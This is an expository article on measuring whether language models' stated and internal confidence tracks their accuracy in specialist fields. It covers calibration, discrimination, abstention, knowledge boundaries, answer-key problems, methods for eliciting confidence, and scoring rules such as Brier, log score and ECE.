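# Measuring whether language models know the limits of their expertise in specialist fields

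## What it means to know the edge of one's expertise

A language model can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. To measure whether a model knows the limits of its expertise, researchers compare how confident it is in its answers with how often they are right. This is fairly easy for everyday facts that anyone can look up, such as the capital of Australia. It is harder in specialist fields because few answers are known for certain, experts disagree about some of them, and others change.

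*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions, illustrates its grading with a question from fuel engineering: what is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place? Coke is the carbon-rich fuel that remains after baking coal without air, and its higher heating value is the heat that a given amount releases when it burns. The right answer is 24.8. The sample wrong answer, "28.0 million Btu per short ton", has the correct unit, the correct number of decimals and a plausible size, but an engineer who relied on it would overestimate the heat in each ton by about 13%. Another sample answer is an admission of uncertainty that suggests checking a reliable source or table.

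An engineer who can check the table doesn't need the model's confidence, but someone without it has little else to go on and would struggle to judge the answer by how it reads. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that people without expertise in a topic are worse at assessing the expertise of others, and that the length of an answer or its lack of expressed doubt might sway them. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy, they could use it to decide which answers to act on and which to take to an expert first.

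### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. The answer "24.8, and I am 80% sure" has a confidence of 80%. A model can write this number when asked, or an analyst can compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so seven right answers out of ten give an accuracy of 70%.

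Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it can't be judged from a single one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

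Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. Servajean and Servajean (2026) call it metacognitive sensitivity in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect because every right answer gets more confidence than any wrong one, but calibration is terrible because answers held with 99% confidence are always wrong. The reverse also happens, as in an example from *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) with one right answer and one wrong one. If both carry 50% confidence, calibration is perfect, but the confidence is useless for choosing between them.

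Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but a user needs both. As Servajean and Servajean note, poor calibration leads the user to misread the stated confidence, and with no discrimination at all, that confidence carries no information about which answer to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models which are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable, because a model whose confidence tracks its correctness flags its 10% of errors. They attribute this difference to calibration, but their own example of the constant 0.7 suggests that calibration is not enough. A model that states 90% for every answer and is right 90% of the time is calibrated but flags none of its errors.

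### Abstention and the knowledge boundary

Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know the heating value of coke". The simplest way to make a model abstain is to withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), treats it as a matter of degree and allows for partial abstention, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...".

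Graders draw the line at different points in that range. Suppose a model is asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, and it replies that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but Jackson and colleagues count the reply as not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the grading rules for SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions. Under those rules, an answer that contradicts the reference answer in any way is incorrect, even if it is hedged. One example marked incorrect names the right footballer, adds a wrong one and ends "but I am not totally sure".

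The knowledge boundary is the line between the questions that a model can answer reliably and those on which it guesses. If a model gives the right heating value for coal however one asks, and a different figure for coke at every attempt, the boundary runs between the two fuels. (To write that a model "knows" something is shorthand for a pattern of this sort in its answers, and implies nothing about awareness.)

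Where the boundary of a model's knowledge falls depends on how much weight one gives to the wording of the question. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, place a question inside the boundary if the model answers it correctly when it picks the most probable token at each step. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) requires only that at least one wording produce the right answer. A later survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), defines both a strict boundary and a looser one that contains it. Let P be the probability that the model assigns to the right answer under a given wording, and ε a threshold. Knowledge lies within the strict, or outward, boundary if the lowest P among the wordings that testers tried exceeds ε. This is the boundary that matters to someone who asks once, in their own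 words. Knowledge lies within the looser, or parametric, boundary, meaning that it is somewhere in the model's parameters, if the highest P among all possible wordings exceeds ε. A model that gives 24.8 for the "higher heating value" of coke but fails on its "gross calorific value", which is the same quantity, has this knowledge only within the parametric boundary.

Some definitions of the boundary also include confidence. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) defines the questions inside the boundary as those a model can answer both confidently and accurately. This is intuitive, but asking whether a model's confidence follows the boundary becomes awkward, since confidence is already part of the definition.

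Not knowing a fact is different from not knowing that one doesn't know it. A model that gives a wrong answer with 10% confidence lacks the fact. If it gives the same answer with 95% confidence, it also fails to recognize that it lacks the fact, and this second failure is what misleads people. Accuracy measures the first kind of ignorance, while calibration and discrimination bear on the second, so a model can do very badly on one and well on the other. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, and therefore has no calibration error. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

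Knowing a fact also differs from being able to do a task. Philosophers call these knowledge-that and knowledge-how, a distinction that Gilbert Ryle brought to scrutiny in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Somebody can know that a piano has 88 keys without being able to play it. For language models, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this gap as the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues apply the distinction to software security in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025). They order tasks from recalling facts, through applying and analysing them, to designing a secure system, and define a model's boundary as the highest level at which it stays reliable.

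The meaning of a model's confidence depends on what it is asked to do. On a factual question, confidence usually refers to an answer the model has already given. On a long or risky task, the useful estimate is the one it gives before starting, because, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a model must know when not to act if failure would have serious consequences. Good calibration on recalled facts is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on tasks, even within one field.

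### Three ways an answer key fails

All of these measurements except abstention depend on which answers are right. A test's answer key lists the answers treated as right, but in specialist fields the key can fail in three ways.

Some specialist fields have too few known answers to test a model well. Examples include parts of medicine and computer hardware whose maker publishes little about its inner workings. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where a treatment decision can mean that nobody ever learns how a patient would otherwise have done. Calibration is measured over groups of answers, so a small group gives an unreliable result. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 90% confidence to ten unrelated answers will still get eight or fewer right about a quarter of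 the time, by chance. The list of correct answers to a single question can also be incomplete. If five answers are correct and the key lists three, the test marks some right answers wrong and the model looks more overconfident than it is. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) criticises earlier tests for relying on such incomplete lists.

The answer key can also be contested when experts or sources disagree, even on plain matters of record. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A model that puts 60% on one date and 40% on the other may be summarizing the evidence fairly, but a grader using a key with a single date can't credit it for that. Some disputes arise because the question is ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between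 two cities without specifying by road or by air, and a clearer question resolves them. Disputes between experts who understand the question in the same way are harder to resolve.

Finally, the correct answer may change or may not be settled yet. A model trained on older text may be confident, with good reason, in an answer that is no longer right. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorts questions by whether their answers last. It generally counts a fact as established if it has stood for 20 to 30 years, and gives the largest known star as an example of a record that was broken quite recently. The survey of knowledge boundaries separates what a particular model doesn't know from what no human knows. An answer key can't cover the second kind until somebody finds the answer.

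### The selection problem

Researchers usually avoid problems with the answer key by leaving out questions that lack a clear answer. SimpleQA includes only questions with a single, indisputable answer that will not change over time, and its makers required supporting sources from two different websites. Jackson and colleagues draw their questions from authoritative publications and drop those that they cannot make unambiguous. Chen and colleagues use only questions with clear-cut answers and exclude contentious ones. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) required Wikipedia to explicitly support every answer in the knowledge test of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, because they wanted facts that the models had probably seen in training.

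These rules are sensible for a test that has to mark answers right or wrong, but together they favor questions about well-documented facts. A model that is well calibrated on those questions may not be well calibrated on others. Making the questions harder does not help. Jackson and colleagues aim for questions that only an expert could answer, but these can still be about documented facts, such as an obscure value in a published table.

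Medicine has long had the same problem. Doctors decide whether to order the definitive test partly by how ill the patient seems, so a diagnostic method judged only on the tested patients can look better or worse than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, notes that this problem is called verification bias in diagnostic medicine, citing Begg and Greenes (1983), and selective labels in machine learning. A question can be used to test a language model only if someone has measured and published the answer. Publication probably also affects how much text about the question the model saw in training, so one would expect accuracy to differ between questions with published answers and those without.

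Some tests also filter for hard questions, which makes a model look worse than it would on ordinary documented questions. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four trial answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues also filtered for questions that were difficult for models. A test score may therefore be higher or lower than the figure for the field as a whole.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical field of 100 questions, 80 have documented answers and 20 do not, and a model states 90% confidence on every question.

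| Questions | Number | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 80 | 90% | 72 | 90% |
| Undocumented | 20 | 90% | 10 | 50% |
| Whole field | 100 | 90% | 82 | 82% |

The test can use only the questions in the first row, on which the model is perfectly calibrated. The model is overconfident by 8 percentage points over the whole field and by 40 on the undocumented questions. The overall figure depends on the mix of questions. If half were undocumented, accuracy would fall to 70%. People may well ask a model a higher proportion of undocumented questions than the field contains, since they could have looked up the documented ones.

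Suppose a second model gives the same answers but states 50% confidence on the 20 undocumented questions. It is calibrated on both the documented and the undocumented questions. It also discriminates better. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random from the whole field, the right one has the higher confidence about 72% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for the first model. On the 80 documented questions, the two models give the same answers with the same confidence, so we could not distinguish them by testing only questions of that kind, even with 8,000 of them.

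## How a confidence is obtained from a model

A language model's confidence in an answer depends on how the analyst obtains it. If the model gives 24.8 as the heating value of coke, the analyst can ask it for a probability, read the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in "24.8", ask it whether 24.8 is correct, repeat the question ten times and count how often the answer is 24.8, or train a second program to predict errors from the model's internal activity. These methods can give widely different numbers for the same answer, so a finding about calibration applies only to the method used.

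### Stated numbers and phrases

Verbalized confidence takes the least work to obtain. The analyst asks the question and requests a confidence in the same message, and a small program called a parser extracts the number from the reply. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. A model might reply with the guess 24.8 and the probability 0.8. Other analysts let the model answer first and ask for its confidence in a second message, as Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) did in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*.

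The confidence numbers that models give are coarse. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt told models to use the full range from 0 to 100 and avoid round numbers, but the replies still contained only 3 to 19 different values. Right and wrong answers therefore often share a value, which limits discrimination. A stated number may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered, stated a confidence, and later either committed to an answer or abstained. The stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

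A model can also express confidence with a phrase, such as "very likely". The analyst then needs a table to convert phrases into probabilities, and this conversion adds error because people disagree about what the phrases mean. To account for this, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) maps each phrase to a spread of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Token probabilities

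A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so token-level confidence exists whether or not anyone asks for it. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer. Analysts therefore often use the length-normalized form that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give:

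confidence = p(y | x)^(1/T) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Here x is the text before the answer, y is the answer, T is the number of tokens in y, and each p is the probability of one token given all the text before it.

Suppose the answer consists of the tokens "24", "." and "8", with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The product, 0.216, is the probability that the model writes exactly these tokens. Its cube root, 0.60, is the length-normalized confidence. Neither figure shows that most of the uncertainty is about the last digit. Predictable words at the end of an answer also raise the normalized score. If the model adds "million Btu per short ton" in six more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the score rises to 0.84, although the number is no more likely to be right.

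Another problem is that different wordings of the same answer divide the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoided this by listing lettered options in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a letter, but few real questions in a specialist field come with four options, one of them correct.

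Even when the answer is a single letter, confidence can be defined as the letter's probability or as its share of the total probability for all the answer letters. If B gets a probability of 0.3, the other letters get 0.1 between them, and the rest goes to words such as "The", the confidence in B is 0.3 by the first definition and 0.75 by the second. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two definitions on the same answers and found that the choice changed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.114 on average.

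### Rating a proposed answer and repeating the question

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. The analyst puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the single token "True", however long the answer is. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic and programming, among other tasks, and found that it separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration was good when the prompt included worked examples and weaker without them. Models also judged an answer more accurately after seeing many of their own attempts at the question. For coke, the prompt might list the attempts 24.8, 28.0 and 25.2 before asking whether 24.8 is true.

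P(True) can separate right answers from wrong ones better than a stated number does, even when the answers are the same. In eight settings, *Knowing Without Naming* reports an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 for P(True) and 0.50 to 0.59 for the stated number. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

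Sampling agreement estimates a model's confidence without asking the model how confident it is. The analyst asks the same question several times, with the model set to vary its replies, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. If ten replies contain 24.8 six times, 28.0 three times and 25 once, the confidence in 24.8 is 60%. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used ten samples per question and found that raising the number to forty improved AUROC in African languages by at most 0.024 for the three models tested.

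For free-text answers, someone has to decide which of the sampled replies agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that analysts usually group replies by meaning instead of exact wording, so "24.8" and "24.8 million Btu" would count as the same answer. Whether "25" also counts depends on how much precision the question requires. Agreement among samples measures stability, so a model that has learned a wrong figure from one bad source may repeat it in every sample. This is a real possibility in thinly documented subjects, where there may be no second source to make the answers vary.

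### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. An analyst records the activations at a chosen point for many questions with known answers, then fits the probe, often just a weighted sum, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a new question, the probe returns the probability that the model's answer is right.

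On factual questions, probes often do much better than the model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested two families of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A probe read at the end of that chain beat the stated confidence in all 24 comparisons, and its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it covers. The probes were better calibrated when read after the model had worked out a solution than before.

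A probe may mostly detect that a question is hard for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. *Knowing Without Naming* tested this by predicting each model's failures from how often five other models failed on the same question. That average reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, against 0.58 to 0.72 for the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is more favorable to probes. After allowing for difficulty, it found that activations read early in the reasoning added little across questions but could still separate two answers to the same question.

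Fitting a probe takes many questions with known answers, which is a practical drawback in specialist fields. An analyst who has few such questions can train the probe on another subject and hope that it transfers. Kadavath and colleagues tried something similar. They trained a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. After training on trivia, the classifier could still predict which mathematics and programming questions the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those subjects.

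### What a user of a closed model can obtain

A closed model is available only through a website or programming interface. Users can get a stated number, a confidence phrase or sampling agreement from its text output. Token probabilities and P(True) require the provider to return probabilities, and a probe requires access to the model's internals.

| Signal | What the analyst supplies | What comes out | Available from text alone |
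|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Question and request for a number | A number in the reply | Yes |
| Phrase | Question and request for a phrase | Words, which a table turns into a probability | Yes |
| Token probability | Question and answer | Probability of the answer's tokens | No |
| P(True) | Question, proposed answer and a true-or-false request | Probability of "True" | No |
| Sampling agreement | The same question many times | Share of matching answers | Yes |
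| Probe | Activations, and known answers for training | Predicted chance of being right | No |

A user without access to probabilities can approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and calculating the share of replies that are "true". Taking ten samples requires ten times as many requests as reading the probability directly.

### Why no signal is best in general

Earlier comparisons disagree about which signal to prefer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options, though models tuned with human feedback needed a simple correction first. Tian and colleagues (2023) found verbalized confidence better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better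 than verbalized confidence. Kim and Kang review this work and note that the studies measured these signals differently. Tian and colleagues lacked token probabilities and estimated them from ten samples, while Ni and colleagues measured them with a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain.

Kim and Kang's own experiment isolates one of these differences. They gave questions from four datasets to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets cover trivia, school science, common misconceptions and exam subjects. Each pairing of a model with a dataset is a setting, which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. For every question, they kept the model's answer, its stated probability and the grade fixed, and computed the token probability of that answer after different preceding texts, which they call scoring contexts. In the bare context, the answer follows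 only the question and the word "Answer:". In another, it follows the prompt that produced it, which asks for a guess and a probability.

| Average over 20 settings | Bare context | Prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
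| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |

When token confidence is measured in the bare context, stated confidence is better on average at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token confidence is better on average when it is measured under the prompt that produced the answers. The answers and the stated numbers are the same in both comparisons. Moving from the bare context to the original prompt raised the token AUROC in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change of context must have changed how token confidence ranks the answers, and no rescaling could undo that.

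ECE changed substantially within individual settings, but in opposite directions, so the averages look stable. In the bare context, the mean absolute gap between the two signals' ECE within a setting was 0.304. Moving to the other context shifted that gap by 0.287, almost its full size. The two signals swapped ranks on calibration in 8 of the 20 settings and on AUROC also in 8, counting only cases where the statistical intervals supported a winner in both contexts.

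Whether stated confidence or token confidence is better can depend on the prompt under which the answer's probability is read, so a claim that either is better is incomplete without specifying that prompt. When a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, Kim and Kang recommend reading the probability under the prompt that produced the answer. This doesn't help someone who wants a model to check a figure from a colleague or a datasheet, since the model never produced that figure under any prompt.

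The wording of the instruction accounts for most of the shift. Kim and Kang tried an intermediate prompt that asks for a short guess and doesn't mention confidence. This alone changed the average AUROC gap from 0.153 in favor of stated confidence to 0.019 in favor of token confidence. Two analysts who both report using "the question without a confidence request" could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

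The level of the token score can be especially misleading for thinly documented subjects. The score was usually below accuracy in the bare context, and above accuracy in all 20 settings under the producing prompt. When a model got fewer than half the questions right, the bare context always gave the lower ECE. A good ECE on undocumented material, where accuracy is likely to be low, might therefore mean only that the scores are low for every answer, right or wrong.

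The same effect appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and small in four of the five main models when they chose among lettered options. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

The researchers also supplied answers for the models to rate. The stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with a correct answer getting only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. Wording made a bigger difference. On trivia questions, the dataset's standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more than the first alternative form on its list. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The wording result suggests that an engineer who asks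 a model to check a part name might get a lower confidence just for using a less common name.

### When most answers are wrong

Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a model's stated confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. They audited open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt and 500 questions per combination. The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with up to ten options. The five models in their main analysis answered 16% to 29% of these correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, for example, was right about 16% of the time but stated about 94% confidence. Token confidence on the same questions was 25 to 60 points lower than stated confidence.

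Stated confidence was not consistently worse than token confidence on the easier benchmarks. The overconfidence was greatest where the models were most often wrong, which suggests they may also be badly overconfident on subjects about which they have seen little text. But the MMLU-Pro results can't show that a lack of text is the cause. The benchmark's questions have settled answers, and many are hard because they take several steps of reasoning. The models are also small, so the results are weak evidence of how overconfident the much larger models that most people use are.

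Some replies contained no confidence that the parser could read. With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on a test of sentiment in short sentences. With the three other versions that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the rate on that test was at least 94%. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lowest rate to 32%. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination with fewer than 80% readable replies, because they considered the readable replies no longer representative of the full set.

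Grimbly's comparison of languages comes closer to the problem of sparse documentation. It uses AfriMMLU, a set of 500 exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages, most of which have little usable text on the web. The amount of text varies while the subject matter stays the same. For seven open models, ECE in the African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence. In English, it was 0.231 for both, so stated confidence was less well calibrated than token confidence only where text was scarce.

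However, the difference did not appear everywhere that text was scarce. On AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it was only 0.009 in the African languages. The two signals also came from separate prompts, and the models chose the same AfriMMLU option under both only 73% of the time. Restricting the comparison to matching answers left a difference of 0.105. The result is a reason to check stated confidence separately on thinly documented material, but it doesn't show how a model behaves when the facts are scarce in every language, because a model that reads Swahili poorly may have seen the same fact many times in English.

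Grimbly's data also show why analysts can't just drop unreadable replies. Under the token prompt in English, the models correctly answered 71% of the questions where their stated confidence was readable, but only 48% of those where it wasn't. Unreadable replies came disproportionately from harder questions. In the African languages, the models looked slightly more accurate with the prompt that asked for confidence than with the other prompt when Grimbly counted only questions with readable replies to both. They were less accurate with it when unreadable replies counted as wrong.

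### Putting a probability into words

Expressing certainty in phrases adds another step at which information can be lost. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this step on its own. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, such as flood risk estimates of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model matches stronger phrases to larger numbers and uses the full range of phrases. They call this calibration, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of any answer.

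GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. Models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Giving them the relevant summary statistics did not help, so they seem to have difficulty choosing the words. The result depends partly on how uncertainty is measured. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the distribution.

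In a thinly documented subject, a reader needs to know whether a probability of 50% rests on plenty of conflicting evidence or on almost none. These results suggest that a phrase may not convey the difference. However, the test didn't include cases of near-ignorance. Even its vaguest distributions had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" may have been a fair description of many of them. The models also weren't asked about their own answers, so the test can't show whether a model that says "likely" is likely to be right.

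### What a test report must state about its elicitation

A report should print the full prompt, any standing instructions and the settings used to generate the reply, because small changes in instructions can change which confidence signal looks better. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), most benchmarks use a single prompt template for stated confidence, which assumes that the phrasing makes no difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend at least two phrasings. The report should also state whether the scale used decimals, percentages or a list of phrases, and include any table used to convert phrases into numbers.

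If the report uses token probabilities, it must explain how the analysts combined them and give the scoring context, which is all the text that preceded the answer when they read its probability. A confidence threshold for abstention holds only for the context in which the analysts set it. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 when the context changed, so a threshold of 0.5 could reject nearly every answer in the first context and accept nearly every answer in the second.

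Analysts should report the number of unparsed replies for each model and prompt, because an overall average can hide a prompt for which almost every reply failed to parse. They should also state whether they dropped these replies or counted them as wrong, and give the accuracy both ways. This matters most in small tests. If a field has only 40 usable questions, four unparsed replies are a tenth of the test, and those four questions may well be among the hardest.

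Finally, the report must say whether the model rated its own answer, another model's or one from the answer key. The exact wording of a supplied answer matters, and the confidence and the grade must refer to the same answer. When Kim and Kang kept the prompt that had produced the model's own answer but scored the answer key's wording instead, mean token confidence fell from 0.732 to 0.273. For a test of 300 fuel questions, an adequate note would print the prompt and say that the model gave its answer and a percentage in the same reply. It would also say that the analysts took the geometric mean of the token probabilities under that same prompt, and that every score refers to the model's own answer. Finally, it would report that 12 replies had no readable percentage and that 3 of those 12 answers were right.

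## How stated confidence is scored

An analyst computes a score from the stated confidence and grade of every answer. The common scores measure different things, and some can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In the example below, two invented models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
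| B | 0.9 | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| B | 0.3 | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between its answers. Model B is overconfident at both confidence levels, by 5 and 7.5 percentage points, but someone who acts only on the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence avoids 31 of its 40 errors. Model B's confidence is the better guide to the limits of its expertise, so a score that ranks Model A first doesn't measure how well a model's confidence indicates those limits.

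### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Analysts average it over all answers, and lower is better. Model A scores (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24. Model B scores (51 × 0.1² + 9 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.7² + 31 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15, so Model B does better.

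The distance between p and y is squared because the plain distance would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected distance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 1 gives only 0.40, so the forecaster would score better by claiming certainty.

Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief. If every other report has a worse one, the rule is strictly proper. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let q be the believed probability that the answer is right, and p the reported one. The expected score is

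q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't contain p, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gives the best expected score. In the example, the expected score is 0.24 for a report of 0.6 and 0.40 for a report of 1.

The rule comes from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, in a 1950 paper. John McCarthy first stated this property clearly in general form in 1956. Rules that have it are called proper, and they also exist for forecasts of quantities, including the interval score for forecasts given as ranges.

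Because the Brier score is proper, a developer who trains or adjusts a language model to improve it can't raise the model's performance on the score by moving its stated confidence away from its true chance of being right. Properness doesn't make the model honest, however, since a model responding to an ordinary prompt may not be optimizing any score.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, because the expected score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest only at p = q. Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is negative below that point and positive above it. Model A scores 0.67 and Model B 0.48, the same order as under the Brier score.

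The two rules differ most on confident errors. The Brier penalty for one wrong answer can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

This can change which model scores better. Suppose Model B stated 0.999 instead of 0.9 on its 60 confident answers, 9 of which are wrong. Its Brier score would rise only to 0.16, still much better than Model A's. Its logarithmic score would rise to 0.84, worse than Model A's 0.67. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the use. The logarithmic score suits cases where an error made with near certainty would be a disaster. But language models sometimes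 state 100% confidence, and one wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinite. The analyst can avoid this by capping the confidence, but the result then depends on the cap.

### Calibration error and its defects

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

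ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Model A has one bin and no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06.

Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so larger gaps get more weight. Model B's is 0.061. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compute it with 20 equal-width bins and note that Humanity's Last Exam, a widely reported test of expert-level questions, uses this measure.

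Both measures rank Model A first. Neither is a proper scoring rule, and a developer can reduce either one to zero by replacing every stated confidence with the model's overall accuracy. Doing so for Model B would erase the useful differences in confidence between its answers.

Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If a model states 0.55 and 0.95 equally often and is right 75% of the time in both cases, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 therefore shows no error, while ten bins of equal width show an error of 0.20. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as highly sensitive to such binning choices.

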